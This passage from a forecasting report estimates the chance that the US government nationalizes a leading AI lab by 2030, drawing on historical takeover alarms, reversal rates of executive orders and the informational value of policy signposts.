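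The alarm over mobile networks began in January 2018, when Axios' *Scoop* (2018) published the contents of a leaked memo and slides by a senior National Security Council official. The documents, which officials at other agencies had already seen, proposed a centralized national 5G network within three years to guard against China. A senior official confirmed the gist to Fortune (2018) but said the debate was at a low level. According to TV Tech, others told the website Recode that the document was out of date and that a staff member had merely floated the idea.

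Ajit Pai, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, quickly rejected any plan for the government to build and run a 5G network, according to Axios' *FCC chairman slams Trump team's proposal to nationalize 5G* (2018). Wireless carriers said it would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fox Business' *U.S. FCC chief says he would oppose federal 5G network*. The government never built the network, and private carriers built their own.

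The alarm over SpaceX was even shorter. On 5 June 2025, President Trump suggested canceling government contracts with Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the spacecraft that carries most NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. The Independent reported that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, then urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. Musk withdrew his threat about five hours after making it, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* (2025).

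Of these cases, SpaceX most resembles a frontier AI lab. It launched the great majority of the Pentagon's satellites, and the government had no good replacement for Dragon. Support for a takeover came from both left and right. ZNetwork's *We Should Immediately Nationalize SpaceX and Starlink* agreed with Bannon about the legal basis, but noted that he wanted control only "until we can get some stable management". The government had still not seized the company by December 2026. Its dependence on SpaceX gave officials a motive to take the company over, but also made a botched takeover dangerous.

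### How well the five cases fit the definition

| Alarm | Who raised it | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1952 | The president | Seizure of the mills | Seizure for 55 days |
| Oil, 1970s | Senators | A new federal oil company | No federal company |
| Banks, 2009 | Investors, a senior senator | Temporary nationalization | A 36 percent stake in one bank |
| 5G, 2018 | A security official | A national network | No federal network |
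| SpaceX, 2025 | A former adviser | Seizure under the Defense Production Act | No seizure by December 2026 |

Only the steel case clearly meets the definition of an alarm. Dodd was speculating, Bannon held no office, and both the oil and 5G plans were mainly about building something new. SpaceX's four-year window runs until June 2029, so that case is unfinished.

The looser list is more useful because the AI alarms of 2026 are just as mixed. They include a cabinet member's threat, a senator's plan for public shares and a phrase in a draft bill. The strict definition would leave only one case, in which the government temporarily took over the mills.

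The five cases also show how the two measures differ. If the steel seizure was too short to count, the false-alarm ratio is 100 percent so far. But if each alarm is counted in a single year, alarms this prominent occurred in only about 7 percent of the 74 years from 1952 to 2025 across the whole economy, and far less often for any one company. So an alarm about a particular company might still be informative, even though nearly all such alarms are false.

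### Takeovers that did happen

Most American takeovers happened in wartime. In July 1918, Woodrow Wilson took over the telegraph and telephone systems six days after signing a resolution that allowed it. Hanna's list for the Second World War has more than 60 entries, one of which covers 3,300 coal mines. Waxman and Weitzman count more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes during that war, and presidents made 71 such seizures in all.

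Many takeovers were brief and changed little about how the company worked. In April 1944, the government seized the Chicago headquarters of Montgomery Ward, a large retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused to obey the War Labor Board. Soldiers carried Avery out of the office. About 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake, and officials gave the company back in less than two weeks. Waxman and Weitzman write that Avery could still run most of its affairs by telephone. When Avery defied the board again that December, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities and kept them until October 1945.

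Since 1952, most federal takeovers have been rescues. The collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 led to Amtrak, which took over passenger services, and later to Conrail, which took over bankrupt freight lines. Bank regulators acquired 80 percent of Continental Illinois in 1984, and a federal corporation took over 747 failed savings institutions after 1989. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and acquired majority stakes in the insurer AIG, the lender GMAC and General Motors.

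Airport security is the main exception. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress replaced private screening companies with a federal agency in just over two months. The companies weren't failing financially, but the attacks exposed their poor work. A catastrophe involving an AI model could have a similar effect, although training about 60,000 airport screeners is probably easier than recreating a frontier lab.

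None of the takeovers since 1952 in Hanna's history resembles the hostile seizure of a successful, leading company in its field. The history is unlikely to have left out many large cases, because Hanna is openly sympathetic to public ownership and counts changes of control as well as of ownership.

### Estimating the rate

A list of takeovers alone cannot show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out alarms that did not end in a takeover. The list of 71 labor seizures, for example, omits threats that employers or unions gave in to. Adding these seizures to the four alarms over oil, banks, 5G and SpaceX would give 71 takeovers in 75 cases, which would misleadingly suggest that almost every alarm comes true.

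For a small set of cases, a common estimate is the rule of succession:

estimated rate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

In the formula, n is the number of alarms and k is the number that ended in a takeover. The formula adds one imaginary takeover and one imaginary false alarm to the record. The result is the right average for someone who, before seeing any cases, thought every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. With no takeovers in five alarms, the simple proportion would be zero, which would imply that a takeover is impossible, while the formula gives 1 ÷ 7, or 14 percent.

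Under the same assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between 1 and 39 percent. The upper end is the rate p at which (1 − p)⁶ equals 0.05. With only five real cases, the estimate also depends heavily on the imaginary ones. Adding half a case of each kind instead, another common choice, lowers it to 8 percent.

Changing what counts as a takeover has an even larger effect. Each row below adds to the one before.

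| Cases counted | Takeovers | Alarms | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five alarms, lasting takeovers only | 0 | 5 | 14% | 1–39% |
| Count the temporary steel seizure | 1 | 5 | 29% | 6–58% |
| Add airport security | 2 | 6 | 38% | 13–66% |
| Add eight rescues since 1970 | 10 | 14 | 69% | 49–86% |

The eight rescues are Amtrak, Conrail, Continental Illinois, the savings institutions, AIG, GMAC, General Motors, and the two mortgage companies counted as one.

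The last row is probably the least reliable, although it looks the most precise. Its interval assumes that the cases are independent, but four of the eight rescues came from one financial crisis and two from the collapse of one railroad. Counting each crisis once would reduce the estimate from 69 to 58 percent.

The last row also leaves out rescues that stopped short of a takeover. The government guaranteed loans for the defense contractor Lockheed in 1971, for Chrysler in 1980 and for several airlines after 2001, and it took only a minority stake in Chrysler in 2009. If those four cases and Citigroup are counted as rescues without a takeover, eight of 13 large rescues led to one, for an estimated rate of 60 percent. Adding each of the 707 banks that received public capital in the financial crisis would lower the rate to about 1 percent.

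The right row depends on the forecast question. A 55-day seizure would count under Kalshi's contract on operational control, but almost certainly not in the running example. Using the wrong row could easily make a forecast wrong by a factor of two.

### Objections to the count

**Forgotten alarms.** Historians write about takeovers and dramatic failures, but seldom about bills that died in committee or memos that nobody leaked. Hanna mentions that President Ulysses Grant and several postmasters general wanted to nationalize the telegraph, and that Congress debated the idea at length before the First World War, but nobody would list each proposal as a separate case. If 15 forgotten false alarms were added to the five alarms, the estimate would be 1 ÷ 22, or about 5 percent.

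But the forgotten alarms were probably weaker than the remembered ones. A deadline from the secretary of war to a named company is more like Truman's order than like a bill that had no cosponsors. The estimate should fall, but perhaps not all the way to 5 percent.

The telegraph also shows why the time limit matters. With a four-year limit, every proposal from Grant's presidency until shortly before 1918 counts as a false alarm. The government then took over the whole system within weeks.

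The five alarms are well known largely because people feared a takeover that did not last or did not happen. A list chosen that way will contain few lasting takeovers, whatever the true rate is. A researcher could run a fairer test by setting the rule for including cases before looking at the results. For example, the list could include every bill since 1952 that would have given the federal government control of a named company or industry, and every public threat of seizure by a president or cabinet member. Until somebody does this, the 14 percent figure is a rough guess, even though it comes from a formula.

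Leaving out wars could make the takeover rate too low, because the US government might come to treat competition with China over AI as an emergency. A Cato Institute essay argues that national emergencies always transfer economic rights from private citizens to officials.

Plant seizures in the Second World War give a rough estimate of how often alarms ended in a takeover. Hanna quotes John Ohly, who wrote a government study of the seizures. In the last three months of the war, officials were taking over about one plant a week, or roughly 13 in all. In about 20 other disputes, they avoided a seizure only at the last minute or because the war ended. If both figures cover the same three months, adding one to each count (Laplace's rule of succession) gives an estimated rate of 14 ÷ 35, or 40 percent. That may well be too high for an AI lab, because most of the disputes were over wages and unions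 at companies making war supplies, under a law that has since expired.

Perhaps none of these cases is relevant, because no earlier company built anything like advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI grows in military and economic importance. They have not seen a credible account of how light regulation could remain stable in the long run.

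They may be right, but greater involvement includes partnership as well as nationalization, so their argument mainly lowers the probability of arm's-length relations. It also concerns the long term, while the running example ends in 2030.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute takes nearly the opposite view of precedent, arguing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. If so, today's calls are normal and a forecaster should discount them, though the pattern doesn't show that such calls always fail. During the First World War, the government took over the telegraph, telephone and radio, the main electronic communications technologies of the time.

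If AI is unlike anything before it, past cases are a weaker guide, and the probability of a takeover could be higher or lower than they suggest. That justifies a wider range of uncertainty but not, by itself, a higher probability. Anyone who argues for a higher one has to explain what about AI would make officials act when they held back from taking over oil, banks and SpaceX.

### A prior for the running example

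In the running example, a lab could come under government control in ordinary times, in a war or similar emergency, or through a rescue, so no single row of the table fits. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each route and add them up. The figures are illustrative, but the takeover rates start from the historical ones.

| Situation before the end of 2030 | Chance of the situation | Chance of nationalization in it | Contribution |
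|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 85% | 6% | 5.1 points |
| War or a comparable emergency | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| Financial rescue of the leading lab | 5% | 40% | 2 points |
| **Total** | 100% | | **About 10%** |

The 6 percent for ordinary times is between the 14 percent from the five remembered alarms and the 5 percent estimated after allowing for forgotten ones. It is closer to the lower figure because the list of five includes cases that barely threatened an existing company. The other two rates are below the historical estimates of 40 and 60 percent because the government would still have to be in control on 31 December 2030. Officials returned many wartime plants within months, and the government's share of General Motors fell from 61 to 33 percent in just over a year.

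The past alarms don't show how to divide the other 90 percent between partnership and arm's-length relations. That split is based on the present situation, in which several labs already meet the test for partnership. Making partnership twice as likely as arm's-length relations gives the probabilities used so far, which are 10 percent for a takeover, 60 percent for partnership and 30 percent for arm's-length relations.

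These figures already include the alarms of 2026, since each takeover rate is the chance of a takeover after an alarm.

Other reasonable inputs give quite different results. A forecaster who thinks that war and rescue are unlikely, and that forgotten alarms were very common, might use rates of 2, 20 and 30 percent and chances of 92, 5 and 3 percent, for a prior of about 4 percent. A more worried forecaster might use rates of 14, 40 and 60 percent and chances of 75, 15 and 10 percent, for a prior of about 23 percent. Committee approval of the bill to block releases, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, would then raise the first forecaster's estimate to about 10 percent and the second forecaster's to about 47 percent.

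## Reversals after a change of government

The 10 percent prior in the running example covers only takeovers still in force on 31 December 2030, so the probability that the government takes control at some point before then must be higher. A new president takes office on 20 January 2029 and could undo much of what Trump had done. The chance that a measure of government control will be reversed affects both the prior and the weight of almost every signpost.

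### Three forecasts that sound alike

A forecaster can ask whether control will begin by a certain date (the Kalshi question), whether it will be in force on that date (the running example), or whether it will last. A safety researcher who designs procedures for a government-run lab cares most about whether control lasts, because a takeover that ended within months would leave little time to use them.

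A simple model with two yearly rates connects the three. Let *o* be the chance that control begins in a year that starts without it, and *r* the chance that existing control ends during a year. If *p* is the probability that control is in force at the end of one year, then a year later:

new p = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × o

Suppose, using illustrative rates, that *o* is 4 percent and *r* is 25 percent. Suppose also that there is no control at the end of 2026, and that control can end no earlier than the year after it begins.

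| End of year | Control has begun at some point | Control is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2028 | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 2029 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| 2030 | 15.1% | 10.3% |

If control has a 75 percent chance of surviving each year, the chance that it lasts another four years once it has begun is 0.75 to the fourth power, or 32 percent. The chance that control begins by the end of 2030 and then lasts that long is about 5 percent. Three forecasters with the same beliefs could report 15, 10 and 5 percent because they are answering different questions about when control begins and how long it lasts.

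A constant reversal rate is unrealistic, because reversals are more likely when a new president takes office. A forecaster might use 10 percent for most years and 40 percent for 2029. Control that began in 2027 would then have a 49 percent chance of surviving to the end of 2030 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9), and control that began in 2028 would have a 54 percent chance.

If government control has a 12 percent chance of beginning by the end of 2028 and a 50 percent chance of surviving the next president's first two years, early takeovers contribute 6 percentage points to the probability of control at the end of 2030. Takeovers under the next president add about 4 points, assuming an 88 percent chance of no earlier takeover, a 5 percent chance of a new one in that case, and a 90 percent chance that the new one is still in force at the end of 2030. The total is 10 percent, the same as the prior from past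 alarms. It would be 16 percent if the forecast left out the chance that the next president reverses an early takeover.

### How long executive orders last

Much of the government's current policy rests on executive orders, which a president can sign without Congress and a later president can cancel the same way. Trump issued 292 of them between 20 January 2025 and 22 October 2026, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026).

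Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to estimate how long such orders last, based on orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower argued that an order's lifespan depends partly on features fixed when it is issued, such as whether it rests on a statute, and partly on the later political climate.

A follow-up study, *Between Two Fires*, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 33 percent of them and substantially amended 11 percent. In an average year, an order had only a 1.1 percent chance of being revoked. The odds were 86 percent lower when the other party controlled Congress, and 83 percent lower when public disapproval of the president was 46 percent instead of 28 percent. *Between Two Fires* attributes these differences to presidents avoiding large policy changes when Congress or the public is likely to punish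 them.

Those effects may be less reliable than they look. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's 2017 data and found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. With the corrected data, they could make most of the main effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing the control variables. The effect of disagreement between the old president and the new one held up best. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23 percent of the revocations in the original data, and most of the orders it revoked were obsolete.

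Lowande and Poznansky separated orders whose effects are hard to undo, such as those that sell land or move staff, from the rest. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the hard-to-undo orders and 30 percent of the others. About 11 percent of all orders ended during the next presidential term, and a successor from the other party raised the chance that an order ended by about 4.5 percentage points.

Recent presidents have been much less restrained in revoking their predecessors' orders. *Between Two Fires* reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Joe Biden signed 42 orders in his first 100 days in 2021, and Ballotpedia counted 21 that directly aimed to revoke Trump's actions. After returning to office, Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders, or 64 percent, within a year, according to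 The Washington Times (2026). At the long-run rate of 1.1 percent a year, he would have revoked about two. He revoked 67 of Biden's orders with a single order of his own, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*.

The long-run rate at which presidents cancel executive orders is a poor guide to an order that gave officials control of an AI lab. Most orders are minor, and many stay in force because nobody bothers to cancel them. An order about AI labs would be prominent, and the next president would have an opinion about it. The recent rate is a better starting point, although it comes mostly from one president who was unusually determined to undo another's work.

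### Which instruments survive

How long a measure lasts after a change of government depends a good deal on the instrument. Biden's infrastructure law and his CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories, were still in place a year after he left. Axios' *How Trump's ruthless first year erased the Biden presidency* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that presidential legacies now last only as long as successors allow. The table ranks six instruments and gives each an illustrative chance of surviving to the end of 2030 under a president from the other party.

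| Instrument | What a new president must do to end it | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Say something different | 20% |
| Executive order | Sign another order | 40% |
| Contract | Cancel it or let it expire | 60% |
| Shareholding | Find buyers for the shares | 70% |
| Statute | Persuade both chambers to repeal it | 85% |
| Transfer of staff and facilities | Help to rebuild a private company | 90% |

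An executive order might have a 60 percent chance of surviving under a successor from the same party and a 40 percent chance under one from the other party. If either party is equally likely to win in 2028, the average is the 50 percent used above.

Transfers come last because a president cannot restore what no longer exists by signing an order. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return tracked armored vehicles and some other military equipment. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped much of the equipment. If officials moved a lab's researchers and chips into a national laboratory, a later president could cancel the project, but that would not bring back the old company.

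The ranking measures durability, not strength. A contract may run for years without giving the government any say over training. A shareholding may survive after officials stop using its votes.

Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* gives a reason to doubt that legal form matters as much as the table implies. Strong interest groups can get Congress to pass a law, while weak ones have to settle for a president's order. The law may then outlast the order because its supporters were stronger. If so, an order with powerful supporters could last as long as a law.

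Foster gives the example of cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal drug law against state-legal sellers. Trump's attorney general withdrew that guidance in January 2018, but two years later the department still did not appear to have resumed enforcement. By then the industry had grown and could defend itself. The same could happen with AI if military units came to depend on a government-controlled lab, or if contractors made money from the arrangement. A forecaster should therefore consider who would lose from a reversal, as well as which document a president would have to sign.

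### Four reversals

Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railroads in December 1917, after wartime traffic had jammed them. In March 1918 Congress passed a law that guaranteed payments to the owners and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. After the war, Wilson's railroad chief asked Congress for five more years, and the unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress agreed to neither, and the companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, with tighter federal regulation than before.

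Wilson was still president when federal control of the railroads ended, but Republicans had won both chambers of Congress in November 1918. The railroads are therefore a fairly close precedent for a takeover that ends under a president who faces an opposition Congress. They are weaker evidence about a takeover with no deadline, because federal control of the railroads was always temporary by law.

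**British steel, 1951 to 1988.** A Labour government took over most of the steel industry in February 1951. The Conservatives won power that October and passed a law in 1953 to sell the companies, but finding buyers took years and one large firm was never sold. Labour nationalized the main companies again in 1967, and the Conservatives kept them nationalized when they governed from 1970 to 1974. Margaret Thatcher's government sold British Steel in December 1988, nine years after taking office. In 2025 Parliament gave ministers power to direct the Scunthorpe steelworks while its Chinese owner still held the shares.

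Two years after each of the Conservative victories in 1951, 1970 and 1979, the British state still owned most of the steel industry, the standard example of an industry passed back and forth between parties. The forecast period in the running example ends less than two years after the next inauguration, so if the US government took full ownership of a lab by 2028, it would probably still own the lab when the period ends. Repeal should also be harder in the United States than in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually pass what it likes.

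A 1946 law gave the US government a monopoly over nuclear materials and the plants that produced them, which lasted through Harry Truman's presidency. In August 1954, 19 months after Dwight Eisenhower took office, a new law let private companies build and run reactors under federal license. The government still owned the reactor fuel until another law in 1964, and it never gave up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Congress loosened control where companies saw a commercial use and kept it where the military interest was strongest. A government could similarly keep a nationalized lab's classified model and return the rest of the business to private owners.

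Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recounts that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to tell the government about plans to train such models and share the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for these reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 and froze unfinished rules, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

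Government testing of AI models continued after the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had set up its AI Safety Institute under older powers, so the revocation did not abolish it, and ARI notes that the institute had support from large AI companies and from both parties in Congress. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it within the standards agency NIST (NIST, 2025). The center renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center had completed more than 40 model assessments by then.

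Compulsory reporting ended when the president changed, while voluntary testing grew. This is only one case, but it suggests that forecasters should discount signposts of nationalization more heavily for the risk of reversal than signposts of partnership. Both the labs and the new administration had reasons to keep the testing, but few people outside the old administration would have fought for the reporting rule.

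### Reversals without an election

Presidents and courts also undo measures during a term. The Supreme Court ended the 1952 steel seizure after 55 days, and the export order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 was temporary.

The Trump administration has also changed its overall direction on AI while in office. Eighteen months after scrapping Biden's order, it was choosing which companies could use new models. A forecaster who expected policy to change only after elections would have missed this shift.

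The reversal rate in the model is 10 percent even in years without a new president. The rate should be higher for government control justified by an emergency, since emergencies end, and for control that a lab is challenging in court. It should be lower once officials rely on the lab for daily work.

When a government withdraws an order mid-term, the forecast should usually move only part of the way back to where it was before the order. The officials have still shown that they were willing to issue it, and they have learned how to do so.

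### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. From January they can investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block nominees. The result does not by itself reverse any executive policy, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

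Congress is a slow route to reversing an order. In *Reversing Executive Action*, Shtrakman studied a 2001 order in which George W. Bush restricted access to presidential records. Neither lawsuits nor bipartisan opposition in Congress settled the matter, and Obama revoked the order the day after his inauguration. Shtrakman concluded that electing a new president is the surest way to change an order. On that evidence, the 2028 election matters far more for the survival of Trump's AI orders than the 2026 midterms did.

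A new law on AI labs would need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

Some Republicans already support such laws. A Democrat and a Republican in the House wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let three senior officials step in when a system is causing harm. In September the Senate blocked a narrower bill by John Kennedy, a Republican. Even the House bill would not count as nationalization in the running example, because it gives officials no say over what a lab trains.

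The election changes the weight of several signposts, in both directions.

| Signpost | Change in weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A committee approves a bill to block releases on a party-line vote | Down | Democratic committees might do this in almost any future |
| A speech by a committee chair calling for a takeover | Down | More chairs will hold that view, whatever the outcome |
| An executive order tightening control of labs | Down | This Congress is less likely to write Trump's orders into law before 2029 |
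| A law on AI labs that both parties support | Up | It is harder to pass and harder to repeal |
| Funding for a federal team to train models | Up | Congress and the president would both have to want it |
| No news of a secret takeover program | Up | Hearings and subpoenas make it more likely that a real program would surface |

If Democratic control raised the chance of committee approval from 60 to 75 percent in futures with nationalization and from 20 to 45 percent in those without it, the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.7. A party-line vote for approval would then raise the probability of nationalization from 10 percent to about 16 percent, instead of to 25 percent. A vote with substantial support from both parties could still have a ratio of 3.

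*Between Two Fires* implies that an opposition Congress should also make Trump more cautious about sweeping new orders, and it may do so slightly. But his use of orders doesn't seem to depend much on Congress, since he issued his 292 while his own party held both chambers and could have passed laws instead.

The election could also affect the financial route to nationalization. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the following days, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). A fall in share prices is much less serious than a lab failing, but a lab that could no longer raise money might need a rescue, which Congress would probably have to fund.

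### Public stakes and the two parties

Government stakes in AI companies have supporters in both parties, including Sanders and Trump, so the next president may be less inclined to sell any shares the government holds. A Democrat who inherited a small stake from Trump might even enlarge it.

A stake could also create its own supporters, as the cannabis industry did. If it paid a yearly dividend to every household, a president who sold it would have to explain why the payments had stopped.

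However, the two parties may want the shares for different reasons. Sanders wants the public to share in the profits, while an administration in a dispute with a lab might value the voting rights more. A new president could keep the shares but hand the voting rights to an independent trustee, which would end government control of the lab without ending government ownership. Nationalization also has opponents close to Trump, such as David Sacks, who has warned against it.

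The effect on the running example is small, because few takeovers would happen through shares. Suppose 3 of the 12 points for an early takeover come from the government acquiring at least half of a lab's votes, and support in both parties raises the survival rate for those cases from 50 to 75 percent. Early takeovers would then contribute 6.75 points to the probability of government control in 2030, up from 6. Support in both parties matters more for a question about whether the government will own any shares.

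### Allowing for reversal only once

Forecasters can easily count the same election twice, because their forecasts already included some of its effect before anyone voted. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress.

Suppose a forecaster in October put nationalization at 10 percent if Democrats won both chambers and 14 percent otherwise, and gave Democrats a 75 percent chance of winning both. The overall forecast would have been 11 percent (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14). A Democratic win in both chambers should then lower the forecast by one point, to 10 percent, rather than by the full four-point gap between the two conditional forecasts. The running example's prior already includes the events of 2026, so it needs no change.

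The midterms are also a weak predictor of who will win in 2028. Republicans took Congress in 1994, and Clinton won reelection two years later. If the midterm result raised the chance of a Democratic president from 50 to 55 percent, the average survival rate for an executive order would fall from 50 to 49 percent, and the contribution of early takeovers would fall from 6 points to 5.9.

Forecasters can make a larger error when they lower a signpost's weight because they expect a reversal. Suppose an executive order placing federal officials inside the leading lab would appear in 60 percent of the futures in which control begins by the end of 2028 and in 20 percent of all others. The likelihood ratio for control beginning is then 3. The table shows what the order implies about control in 2030, using the probabilities from the worked case.

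| What happens | Futures out of 1,000 | Futures with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Control begins by 2028 and survives to the end of 2030 | 60 | 36 |
| Control begins by 2028 but ends before then | 60 | 36 |
| Control begins in 2029 or 2030 and is in force at the end | 40 | 8 |
| None of these | 840 | 168 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 248 |

Control is in force at the end of 2030 in 44 of the 248 futures with the order, or about 18 percent. The order appears in 44 percent of the futures with control in force at that date and 22.7 percent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The ratio is lower than 3 because the order is just as common before takeovers that do not last as before those that do, and no more common than usual before takeovers that start later.

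A forecaster can use the ratio of 3 to update the chance that control begins and then apply the survival rate, or use the ratio of 1.9 to update the 2030 forecast directly. Both methods give 18 percent once the forecaster includes later takeovers. But a forecaster who used 1.9 and then halved the result because the next president might undo the takeover would end up at about 9 percent, which is lower than the original 10 percent even though the evidence made a takeover more likely.

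## Choosing weights for signposts and testing them

A forecaster who has a likelihood ratio for each signpost and has allowed for reversals can still waste a lot of effort by watching only the signposts with the highest ratios. A likelihood ratio measures how much a signpost would change the forecast if it appeared, but not how likely it is to appear.

### Strong signposts that seldom appear

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent probability of nationalization and has time to follow only one of two signposts.

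| | Signpost A | Signpost B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing if nationalization is coming | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of appearing otherwise | 1% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 2 |
| Overall chance of appearing | 2.8% | 48% |
| Forecast if it appears | 71% | 33% |
| Forecast if it does not | 18.5% | 7.7% |
| Expected squared change in the forecast | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Signpost A would move the forecast much more than Signpost B if it appeared. But 97 times out of 100 it doesn't appear, and the forecast then falls only from 20 to 18.5 percent. Signpost B moves the forecast by 12 or 13 points whether it appears or not.

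To get the last row, the forecaster squares each possible change, multiplies it by its probability and adds the results:

A: 0.028 × 0.514² + 0.972 × 0.015² ≈ 0.008

B: 0.48 × 0.133² + 0.52 × 0.123² ≈ 0.016

Squaring the changes connects them to the Brier score, which forecasting tournaments often use. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the expected squared change equals the average improvement in the Brier score from learning whether the signpost appeared. B scores about twice as high as A on this measure, although A's likelihood ratio is five times as high as B's. The likelihood ratio ignores how often a signpost appears, and so does the noise-to-signal ratio that economists use for currency crises.

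The next table applies the measure to nationalization in the running example, using its 10 percent prior and the likelihoods given earlier. The leak is confirmed news of a secret takeover program. If such a program exists, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming public.

| Signpost | Likelihood ratio against the other two end states | Chance of appearing | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
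| Officials order a change to a training run | 10.9 | 7% | 0.0158 |
| A committee approves the bill to block releases | 3 | 24% | 0.0071 |
| Congress funds a federal training team | 4 | 13% | 0.0064 |
| An order makes the lab withdraw a model | 2.6 | 27% | 0.0055 |
| A secret takeover program leaks | 10 | 1% | 0.0017 |
| The lab gives officials early access | 1.3 | 72% | 0.0016 |
| The government buys a 5 percent stake | 1.5 | 35% | 0.0010 |
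| Officials threaten to use the Defense Production Act | 1.25 | 41% | 0.0003 |

The leak has nearly the same likelihood ratio as the training order but about a ninth of the value. A leak would still be strong evidence; the low value only means that waiting for one is a poor use of time. Actively searching for signs of a program might be worthwhile. If a search for unusual hiring and construction raised the chance of exposing a real program from 10 to 50 percent, the value would rise to 0.009, more than that of the committee vote.

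The ranking also depends on the question. A forecaster who cares equally about all three end states can add up the squared changes for each. Early access then scores 0.138 and the committee vote 0.011, because early access is much better at separating partnership from arm's-length relations.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, built a way of finding informative questions around the same idea. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a trial in which the distant outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. It went as follows:

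1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, for about an hour each. They asked for an event that was at least 10 percent likely by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise the person's estimate of the risk. They then asked for a later event that would raise it again. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is a conditional tree.
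2. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these and other quick judgments to cut the list to about a dozen.
4. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and what they would believe about extinction if it happened. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions.

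The researchers scored each question by how much uncertainty its answer should remove:

information value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Here *p* is the current forecast, *q* is the chance that the event happens, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the forecasts if it does and if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for an even chance. Dividing the result by H(*p*) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. The shares for signposts A and B are 3.6 and 10.8 percent, so B is three times as informative as A on this measure and about twice as informative on the other. Different measures can also rank questions differently, so a forecaster should pick one before seeing the results.

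Among the superforecasters, the best question removed 6.3 percent of the uncertainty. It was about AI systems accidentally killing over a million people, followed by an ineffective global response. Most other questions removed far less. Questions for 2030 from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

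These results rest on eight people, and on questions from platforms that weren't written to be informative about extinction. A single answer could also dominate a question's score. The top question for 2030, about AI systems stopping many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, owed much of its score to one superforecaster who gave it a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The quick screening round predicted the experts' views poorly, since a question that the researchers had picked at random from the low-ranked half came second with the experts for 2030. Interviewers also noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and signpost A is attractive because it is such an event.

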